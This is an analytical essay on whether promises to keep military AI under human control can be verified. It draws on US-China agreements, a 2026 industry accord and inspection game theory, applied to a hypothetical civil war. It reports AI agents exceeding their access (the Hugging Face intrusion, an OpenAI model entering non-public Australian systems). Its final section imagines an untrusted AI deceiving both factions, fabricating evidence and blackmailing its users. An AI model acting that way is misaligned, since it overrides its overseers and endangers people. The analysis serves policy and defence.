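In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on a later summit. Read literally, this promise forbids only a nuclear launch that no human decided on, and discovering such a launch afterwards would be too late to help. A state could install software capable of launching by itself and still say it had left the decision to people.

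Neither country can see much of the other's command system from outside. Satellites can photograph silos and mobile launchers, and intelligence agencies can intercept some communications, but a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program ordered the launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have let a small crew in a bunker launch missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. The Western public learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

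Inspection would be extremely risky here. An inspector who confirmed that a human had to approve a launch after a warning would also learn who that human was and how the order reached the missiles. An enemy could use that information to block the order.

Leaders have their own reasons to keep this promise. A president who let a program decide would give up the most important power of the office and risk a war started by a software fault. Perimeter shows that a leader who fears a surprise attack may want a system that can work without him, but even that system apparently kept people in the bunker. Leaders would have less reason to keep a pledge against untrusted AI, because a general who is losing a war could gain a great deal by breaking it.

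The nuclear promise would also permit much of what that pledge forbids. A president could ask an untrusted AI whether to launch, take its advice and give the order himself without breaking the promise.

### Human involvement in major operations

On 19 November 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on a broader rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

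No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". If an American official accused China of breaking Bessent's rule, Beijing could reply that it never accepted the rule, and nobody outside the meeting could prove otherwise.

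The governments have also not said which operations count as major or how much a human has to do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation is enough, one signature could cover all 37,000 people whom Israel's Lavender system marked as suspected militants. Even if a commander has to confirm every strike, the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each target might be enough.

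Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain human, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He added that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and each extra minute a person spends on a decision reduces that speed. If commanders did start approving whatever the machine proposed, the change would happen inside the headquarters, and the other side would probably learn of it only if an officer disclosed it.

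In the civil war described earlier, a rebel commander could use the forbidden system to plan an offensive, then read the plan and sign the order. This would break the pledge against untrusted AI but comply with the Shenzhen rule, because he was involved.

### Six companies and the words "we believe"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI. The signers write that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits.

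It is almost impossible to prove that a company has broken a promise in this form, because a company that sets up none of the four layers can still believe that it should. An accuser would have to show that the company's leaders did not hold that belief, and no auditor can examine what they believe. Even if the sentence began with "each company should", it would give no deadline for setting up the layers.

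Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements the American government makes with private companies. The writer's team negotiated such agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can set conditions on foreign deals that might threaten national security. By law, the conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

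The writer finds nothing in the accord that legally compels a signer to do anything. More importantly, in the writer's view, the accord leaves the companies with the same commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. It is also less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. The writer sees promising ideas in it but thinks others will have to create the conditions for them to work.

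The document uses "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Every signer would know if a year passed without a meeting, but they could meet every month without agreeing on anything.

The same choice of words would matter between the two commands in the civil war. If they wrote, "We believe each side should refuse help from AI that it cannot vouch for," a rebel general could sign, start using such an AI that night, and truthfully say that his beliefs had not changed. If they wrote, "On the first day of every month, each side will give the mediator a list of the models it runs," he could still send a false list, but that would be a specific lie, which a captured laptop or a defecting officer could later expose. Failing to send a list would be an obvious breach.

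Trump defended the accord as "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Self-policing could have some effect, because the signers are competitors and each has a reason to expose another that cuts corners. But all six would save time and money if nobody looked closely. A better defence is that a stronger agreement was probably not available. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. He was unlikely to impose strict rules on the companies. The accord at least gives a later government a short list of controls that all six have endorsed.

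### The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents

The third set of promises concerns accidents. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first round in the United States in September. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

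It is unclear whether that round took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to the responsible department. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. By early December neither government seemed to have published an account of a meeting that day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that at the Shenzhen summit a week before 27 November both leaders promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

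Neither government had publicly put checks on the other's compliance on the agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges would teach each side how the other tests its models, but not what the tests found or which models the other's army was running.

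The incident channel is also largely undefined. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other, but neither has published a duty to use it, so a government that stayed silent about a serious accident would not have broken any published commitment.

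### What self-reporting can do

Even so, a working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company, an early public accusation would have drawn a sincere but false denial. Through a private channel, Washington could have asked about the break-in, and Beijing could have replied that it was checking.

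Officials could also have used the channel to compare evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, if each government trusted the other enough to share its half.

A channel would do much less to shorten the time operators take to discover what their AI has done. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it, so a channel could have saved at most that day. EconoTimes reports that in the Australian Medicare case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A channel might have saved the few weeks between OpenAI's discovery and the Australian government's, but not the two months in which nobody knew.

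American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such talks have an advantage over talks on AI, because both crews in a near collision at sea have usually watched the same event and can compare their radar tracks and video. After an AI intrusion, the victim and the operator hold different records, and each would have to take the other's largely on trust.

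A government that reported the escape of an unreleased model would also reveal that the model existed and that the government's security had failed. OpenAI had to disclose an internal prototype to explain the July intrusion. A government might accept such disclosures to avoid a war, but it would be tempted to keep smaller incidents secret.

### Why silence proves little

Voluntary reporting can do little to show that a rival is keeping a pledge. Suppose a mediator thinks there is a 10% chance that a faction is cheating, that cheats never report anything, and that an honest faction has a 16% chance of reporting an accident in any one year. After a year of silence, the mediator should raise the estimate only to about 12%, because most honest factions would have been silent too.

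Under those assumptions, a report would clear the faction completely. But cheats would soon notice this and start reporting small accidents. If they did so as often as honest factions, the mediator would learn nothing from either a report or silence, and the estimate would stay at 10%. A cheat could even report a deliberate breach as an accident and blame its agents.

Self-reporting is more trustworthy when the sender also wants the problem solved. An AI that nobody controls threatens both governments. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as subjects for the talks. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that incident notification and uncontrollable agents were among the most practical places to start.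 In the civil war, a similar channel could have warned both commands about a dangerous system before it offered either of them help, but a command that accepted the offer would then have had every reason to stop reporting.

### Why rivals sign promises they cannot check

None of these promises would stop a general from secretly taking a plan of attack from an untrusted AI. The table lists what would count as breaking each promise and what a party would have to reveal if it allowed a proper check.

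| Promise | What would break it | Who outside could notice | What a check would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A launch that no human decided on | Probably nobody in time | How launch orders reach the missiles |
| Human involvement in major operations (2026) | A major operation launched by AI alone | Probably nobody, unless an insider talked | War plans and targeting systems |
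| White House accord (2026) | Failing to hold any meetings | The other signers | Unreleased models and test results |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Nothing, while there is no duty to report | A victim that had traced an attack | Security failures and unreleased models |

One reason to sign a pledge is to send a signal, but a cheat can sign as easily as an honest party, so a signature is weak evidence of which one a rival is. It may be better evidence of the wider relationship. Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option". Agreeing with Trump about AI was an easy way for China to keep relations friendly. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, said in the same newspaper that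 Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks.

Talks may also be useful before there is anything to check, because officials who have met are more likely to know whom to call and to recognise an unusual message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

A public promise can influence the signer's own staff as well. An officer ordered to let a program launch an attack can point to what his president agreed to, and an officer considering talking to a journalist can report that the promise was broken. But a promise can also reduce the evidence available to outsiders, because it gives commanders a reason to stop publications like those that revealed Chinese military work with Llama.

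Some signers hope that vague promises will become firm rules, but the record so far is mixed. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more military decisions than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but only Bessent has described its terms. The companies' 2026 accord is less detailed than their 2023 commitments. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

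Proposals for real checks also have to overcome the suspicion that they serve one side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with continuing access to training. Zhao notes that Amodei combined this with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing is likely to judge the plan partly by how far it would set China back in the race. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao says the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role in a laboratory. A check that both sides might accept probably could not be tied to chip restrictions.

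The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 suggests what can happen without inspection. It banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. The treaty did not stop the programme, but it let other governments accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its word, not merely of building weapons they disliked.

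A promise can serve as a standard for accusations only if both sides have accepted its wording. The incident channel meets this condition because both governments announced it, but Bessent's rule on military operations does not. With a pledge against untrusted AI, rivals may also disagree about which systems are untrusted. Bessent has called Chinese AI models "dangerous", while China would presumably vouch for them. The pledge would forbid very little if each side could vouch for its own models, but if each side could reject the other's, it could forbid models that the other army uses every day.

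The two commands in the civil war could reduce this problem by naming the forbidden system in their pledges and agreeing on a few duties that a mediator can see them perform. For example, each could promise to report any contact with the system within a week and to answer the mediator's questions by a fixed date. A side that cheated might still meet every deadline with lies, but if the truth came out later, the mediator could compare it with the dated answers, and the cheat could not claim to have misunderstood its promise.

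## How the chance of being caught changes the value of cheating

A rebel command that has promised not to enlist an untrusted AI may do so anyway if it expects to gain more than it risks. Game theorists have studied such choices since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets out a simple model in which a potential cheat makes one decision and both sides know what each outcome is worth.

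### How likely timely detection has to be

In the civil war described earlier, suppose that the rebels gain and lose nothing if they keep the pledge. If they cheat and the government does not find out in time, they gain *d*. If it does find out in time, they lose *b*, perhaps because foreign governments cut off their aid. With a chance *s* of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − *s*)*d* − *sb* on average, so it does not pay if *s* is at least *d*/(*d* + *b*). (In the earlier formula for judging accusations, *d* stood for the chance of catching a cheat.)

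If the gain and the loss are both 10, the threshold is a 50% chance of detection. At 40% the rebels would gain 2 on average by cheating, and at 60% they would lose 2. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *d* to *b*, so the units could be money or territory.

Detection counts towards *s* only if it comes before the offensive starts. If investigators eventually expose 90% of cheats, but only half of those in time, *s* is 45% and cheating is worthwhile. Several of the unauthorised AI actions of 2026 came to light only after two to four months, probably too late to count.

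Avenhaus also considers a cheater whose gain grows until he is caught, as it might if he diverted a little nuclear material from a plant every month. If he gains 1 each month and loses 10 if caught, a reliable inspection every nine months makes cheating unprofitable. An AI's plan of attack could deliver most of its value on the first day, so regular inspections would reduce the gain much less.

The rebels also act on their own estimate of *s*. A government's secret detection method, however good, deters nobody until the government reveals that it exists, and revealing it may help cheaters avoid it.

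### When cheating could win the war

If the gain rises to 90 and the loss stays at 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 90%. With a gain of 990, it is 99%. A decisive gain also tends to reduce the loss, because a defeated rival cannot punish anyone. Rebels who have captured the capital, for example, have little to fear from the government they overthrew. If the loss falls to zero, only certain detection would deter cheating. Foreign governments could still punish the winners, but they often come to terms with whoever controls a country.

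Two armies at war have few punishments left to threaten, even before either side has won. The usual one is to respond in kind. James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that reciprocity was the key to whether armies obeyed the laws of war (cited in Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*). But here, responding in kind would leave the untrusted AI working for both armies.

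Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible, because of their unique political value. By the same reasoning, a pledge not to use untrusted AI would be easier to keep if the AI provided only a convenience, such as faster translation, than if it could win the war.

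When the chance of detection is low, only a large penalty will deter cheating. In the earlier data centre example, 3,200 random checks had a 3% chance of finding one planning session hidden among a million honest messages. At that rate, the cheat's loss if caught would have to be 32 times his gain to deter him.

A threat to sabotage the cheat's project could work where a threat of later punishment would not, because sabotage reduces the gain from cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disrupt it, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The victim would act before it lost, so it would not have to survive a defeat to carry out its threat. But the paper has large state projects in view, whose data centres a rival can find. A single copy of an AI that advises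 a general could run on a few dozen chips in a basement. A government that attacked on suspicion alone would sometimes hit rebels who had kept their word.

### What false accusations do to an honest side

Honest rebels also lose if the government sometimes accuses them falsely. Let *f* be the rate of false alarms, and suppose that a false accusation harms the rebels as much as a correct one. Honest rebels then lose *fb* on average, so honesty is at least as good for them as cheating only if (*s* − *f*)*b* ≥ (1 − *s*)*d*.

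In this example, a party gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 10 if accused. If the test catches 80% of cheats and accuses 10% of honest parties, honesty is the better choice, because cheating raises the expected loss by 7 and brings an expected gain of 2. If the test catches 50% and accuses 20%, cheating is the better choice, because the expected loss rises by only 3 and the expected gain is 5. With no false accusations, catching 50% would be just enough to deter cheating. The table gives the chance of timely detection needed to make honesty the better choice.

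| Gain from cheating | Loss if accused | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 990 | 10 | 99% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 19% | 28% |

When the gain is large, false alarms hardly change the threshold, because the threshold is already close to 100%. They matter far more when the punishment is heavy. In the last row, a false alarm rate of 20% nearly triples the detection rate the government needs.

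If a test accuses honest parties as often as it accuses cheats, *s* equals *f* and the left side of the inequality is zero. No punishment can then deter cheating unless detection is certain. The detector described earlier would have this problem because it recognises AI but cannot tell one model from another. The rebels would expect the same punishment whatever they did, so the threat of it would give them no reason to refuse the forbidden system's help.

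Avenhaus allows a false alarm to harm the accused party less than a correct accusation does, which is realistic if an innocent party can clear its name. If doing so halved the harm, the 60% threshold in the first row would fall to 55%.

Punishing accidents has much the same effect as false alarms. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount how German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and the mutual restraint ended. A pledge that made no allowance for accidents could fail in a similar way, because a command's permitted agents might accept a forbidden system's help without orders.

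Better tests also change how often rivals cheat. The earlier comparison of how often accusations are right assumed a fixed share of cheats. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, let the rival respond to the test. In his example, the rival cheats 53% of the time under a test that signals guilt for 30% of violators and 20% of honest parties, but 12% of the time under one that signals guilt for 76% of violators and 10% of honest parties.

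An inspector who sees a guilty signal from the poor test should be 63% sure of a violation, but only 50% sure if it comes from the better test. The better test leaves more doubt because it makes the rival much less likely to cheat in the first place. Officials in the Reagan administration had demanded verification that left little ambiguity, and O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal. His better test reduces cheating, which is what an inspector should want. It also makes a clean result more reassuring, since the chance that a cleared party cheated falls from 50% to 3%.

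O'Neill also found an exception, with different payoffs, in which a better test raised cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test was most useful to an inspector who accused only on strong evidence, and the rival took advantage of that caution. Both sides still preferred the new test because the inspector made fewer false accusations.

### Why a rival might cheat some of the time

So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but a government also has to decide whether an inspection is worth its cost. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If they checked everyone, everyone would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines, but if they checked nobody, many people would ride without paying. In equilibrium, passengers ride without paying just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

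The same reasoning applies to the pledge. Suppose an inspection always detects cheating. The government loses *c* if cheating goes undetected, *a* if it is detected, and *e* if it inspects honest rebels. If the rebels cheat with probability *q*, inspecting reduces the government's loss by *c* − *a* with probability *q* and adds a loss of *e* with probability 1 − *q*. These balance when *q* = *e*/(*e* + *c* − *a*). If the rebels cheated more often, the government would always inspect, and cheating would no longer benefit them. If they cheated less often, the government would stop inspecting, and they would be tempted to cheat more.

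With *c* = 10 and *a* = 3, the rebels cheat 12.5% of the time if an inspection costs 1, and 50% if it costs 7. Avenhaus derives a more general formula that allows for inspections that miss cheating. If inspections caught only 70% of cheating, these rates would rise to about 17% and 59%.

The loss *b* does not appear in the formula, so a heavier punishment would not change how often the rebels cheat. The government would inspect less often, because it would expect the punishment to deter the rebels. If *d* and *b* are both 10, the government inspects half the time, and if *b* rises to 90, it inspects only 10% of the time.

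The government can avoid this result by announcing in advance how likely it is to inspect and committing to that probability, as the inspector does in Maschler's (1966) *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. If the government announces that it will inspect slightly more than half the time, the rebels would lose by cheating, so they keep the pledge. The government's only loss is then the cost of the inspections. The table compares its average losses for *d* = *b* = 10.

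| Cost of inspecting honest rebels | How often rebels cheat without an announcement | Government's loss without an announcement | Government's loss with an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 50% | 5 | 3.5 |

Once the rebels are honest, every inspection looks like a waste, and the government will be tempted to skip some. A mediator could remove that temptation by drawing lots in front of both sides and carrying out the inspections himself. But announcing an inspection rate isn't always worthwhile. If the gain from cheating were 90, the government would have to inspect 90% of the time to deter it. Each inspection lowers its payoff by 7, so it would lose 6.3 on average, and would do better by accepting that the rebels will cheat half the time.

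Avenhaus argues that nobody can show that honesty is a stable outcome without working out what a party would gain by cheating. This is a reply to officials who have complained that analysts insult treaty members by assuming that they might cheat.

### Why a fixed number of inspections is easy to exploit

Treaties usually allow a fixed number of inspections, so a rival can count the visits and choose when to cheat. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Dresher (1962) examined how an inspector should spread inspections over a period when there are too few to cover all of it. The table applies a formula from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) to a 12-month pledge. This assumes that the rival cheats in at most one month, that an inspection in that month always catches it, and that it then loses as much as it would have gained by cheating undetected.

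| Inspections allowed in 12 months | Cheat's average gain, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 9 | 1% |
| 12 | 0% |

A rival that plans to cheat benefits from waiting, because each inspection leaves fewer for the remaining months. In von Stengel's game, when the inspector announces a random schedule in advance, the rival cheats only after the last inspection.

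A mediator could avoid the problem by tossing a coin every month to decide whether to inspect. He would make six visits in an average year, the same number as under the fixed quota that leaves the cheat with 18% of his gain. But the rebels would face an even chance of detection each month, and cheating would gain them nothing on average. However, nobody could promise a maximum number of inspections, and about one year in 14 would bring nine or more.

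Von Stengel also found that if the penalty is proportional to the gain, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how often the rival has already cheated or how much each violation is worth. This would help a mediator who cannot know what happened in months without a visit.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments bargain over the number of inspections because each visit can reveal secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

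In the inspection game, these secrets are part of the exposure cost *e*, meaning all the secrets a party gives up when its rival inspects it. The government could hardly expect to search the rebels' headquarters without opening its own, so each inspection would bring a visit from people who might report to the enemy. The exposure cost therefore affects how often the rebels cheat. If a less intrusive inspection cut *e* from 7 to 1, cheating would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

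In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk that inspections will help a rival attack. In their model, a deal must make the inspected side transparent enough for its rival to catch cheating, but not so transparent that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack. When no level of access meets both requirements, the states arm or fight, although both would have been better off with a deal.

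Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. His obstruction made it look as if he had weapons to hide, and contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

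Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always agree to limit even decisive weapons, however tempting it was to cheat, and would never need perfect monitoring. If a state stood to gain 990 by cheating undetected and lose 10 by being caught, for example, a 99% chance of detection would be enough, and states could reach it by allowing more inspections. But the model assumes that inspections sometimes miss cheating and never accuse an honest state, which may not hold for AI. A test that sometimes mistook a permitted AI for a forbidden one would break that assumption, and if cheating brought a decisive advantage, monitoring could tolerate few errors.

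Coe and Vaynman expect a side to lose a lot by exposing its secrets to inspectors when the forbidden activity is small, quick, easily mistaken for a permitted one, and carried out beside other secret work. Using an untrusted AI to plan offensives closely fits this description. To find it, inspectors might have to look at a headquarters' computers while staff were preparing the next attack. Closed societies also lose more from such exposure than open ones, so inspection would harm the rebels more than the government.

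Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classified 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the technologies are used in armies and economies. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more beyond what they came to inspect when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Used throughout the army and economy |
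|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian uses** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited access |
| **Hard to tell them apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

AI probably belongs in the bottom right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". A pledge against untrusted AI is harder still to verify, because it requires telling two AI systems apart. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set aside politics and other influences on whether states agree, so agreement in the dead zone may still be possible. Two factions that both feared the AI more than they feared each other might accept burdens that the superpowers refused, though the record suggests they would have little precedent.

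### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better technology could make exposure to monitoring more harmful. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The software that detects a forbidden run could also reveal how often a laboratory experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly the country could mobilise them for war. A state would also have to consider what its rival's future AI could infer from data the rival had stored.

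Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, making its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government then demand more proof. Inspectors ask for greater access, which makes the inspected state fear spying even more. A more powerful monitor can therefore reduce the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

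Daley argues from incentives and does not measure how strong the effect is. The effect also depends on whether the monitored side has to consent. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 study in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes monitoring that needs the other side's cooperation from methods that do not, such as monitoring by satellite. Better satellites make agreement easier, because the rival would be watching anyway and the agreement exposes nothing new. But satellites cannot see a model running on a small group of chips, so Daley's concern applies fully to the pledge.

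The cycle could be worse with an untrusted AI involved, because inspections could expose the government's secrets to the AI it was trying to keep out of the war. Rebels who had broken the pledge could give their inspection data to that AI, which might get far more out of it than the human analysts and permitted software that honest rebels would use.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

A check can expose fewer secrets if it is designed to reveal only one fact. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes two approaches from nuclear disarmament. An information barrier measures a warhead but shows inspectors only whether it passed. A zero-knowledge proof lets them confirm that two objects are the same without learning what either is like inside. Each side also needs to be able to verify that the equipment collects nothing else, which the study calls "demonstrable control". A promise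 not to collect other information would not be enough, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers.

To verify the pledge, such a check might confirm that a computer runs only models from the approved list, without revealing what the rebels ask them. The hash comparison described earlier could do part of this. Daley wants any such system to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can separate proof of compliance from its secrets and verify what the inspectors kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but he does not think it shows that the method would work against a hostile state.

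Better engineering cannot remove every limit on verification. Even a perfect check of one computer cannot reveal what the rebels are doing on another they have hidden, and declaring a site still shows the enemy where to strike.

Filtered checks could still make a large difference. If inspecting a declared headquarters revealed almost nothing, the mediator could visit every month, and cheaters would have to move their AI elsewhere, where they would be more likely to be caught.

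### Punishment agreed in advance

The rivals could also agree beforehand on a punishment larger than any possible gain from cheating. With an announced inspection rate, a heavier punishment lets the mediator inspect less often, so both sides expose less. If cheating gains 10 and the loss from being caught rises from 10 to 90, the mediator needs to inspect only 10% of the time instead of 50%.

An honest side will accept heavy punishments only if false alarms are rare. Suppose cheating gains 90 if it goes undetected, the test catches 80% of cheats, and keeping the pledge is worth 5 to each side. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the punishment must be at least 26 to deter cheating. An honest side then loses about 2.6 on average to false accusations, so the pledge is still worth signing. At a rate of 20%, the punishment must be at least 30, and an honest side loses 6 on average, so it would do better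 not to sign.

The punishment must also work after the cheater has won. Before either side could start cheating, both could deposit something valuable with the mediator, such as money in a foreign bank. The mediator could then give the cheater's deposit to the victim or its refugees. But in the 10% case the deposit would have to be worth 29% of the gain from cheating, and if that gain is control of the country, neither faction could afford it. Smaller deposits might deter breaches that gain less.

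In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) considers a company or state that breaks an agreement in order to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. He suggests that the world publicly agree that anyone who does this should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence that shared human values would know about this public agreement and could refuse to reward its makers, or punish them. People tempted to cheat would have to worry about this in advance.

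This would not require inspection, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives somewhat. It relies on an AI that is roughly aligned with human values. He accepts that a misaligned AI might ignore the agreement, but answers that building one would be foolish anyway. That answer is weaker in the civil war, where the AI already exists and the rebels may be desperate enough to take the risk. If the untrusted AI wanted the rebels' help, it would have no reason to punish them for breaking a pledge meant to exclude it.

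### The untrusted AI as a witness

The untrusted AI would know better than anyone which side had enlisted it, and unlike a missile, it could tell an inspector. None of the work on inspection games above considers a forbidden weapon that could inform on its owner, so any prediction of what the AI would do has to come from reasoning about its incentives.

An AI that wanted influence over both factions could falsely tell the government that the rebels had accepted the AI's help, and tell the rebels the same about the government. If each believed it, each would conclude that the pledge had failed and that refusing help only left it weaker, so both would accept and the claims would become true. The AI would also have a reason to lie if the rebels really had enlisted it, since denying this would protect the arrangement.

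If the AI would make the accusation whether or not it was true, the accusation is not evidence. A mediator who thought there was a 10% chance that the rebels were cheating should still think so after hearing it. Even if the AI always reported a real breach and invented one half the time when there was none, the estimate should rise only to 18%. The AI might also tell the truth about small matters for months to win trust for one important lie.

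The AI could offer documents to support its story, but those would need checking too, because a system that had broken into the rebels' network could steal a genuine battle plan and claim to have written it. Its claims are useful only when they lead to something a person can confirm independently, such as a building full of undeclared computers or an officer who signed for them. Even then, the mediator would have to ask whether the AI had set up the building itself, perhaps through contractors who did not know whom they were working for.

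Following up every tip could also do harm. The AI could accuse honest rebels of hiding computers in their most secret bunker, and an inspection would expose the bunker to the government. If its tips led directly to punishment, they would raise the false alarm rate. When the gain and loss are both 10 and the test catches 80% of cheats, cheating becomes the better choice once more than 60% of honest parties are punished. An AI that could reliably get innocent people accused could therefore push both sides into breaking the pledge.

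The AI could also blackmail the rebels. Once they had accepted its help, it would have proof that they had broken their word, and it could threaten to send that proof to the government or to their foreign supporters. The heavier the agreed punishment, the more the AI could demand for keeping the secret. This risk gives a cautious commander a reason not to enlist the AI, but it would also make it harder for a commander who was already using the AI to stop.

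The two commands could make the AI's lies easier to expose by agreeing to give the mediator every message the AI sends them, in full and within a day. If the AI had sent each command the same accusation about the other, the mediator could show them both messages. Each command would then know that the AI was trying to turn them against each other, and would have a reason to wait for better evidence before accepting its help, though both accusations could still be true.
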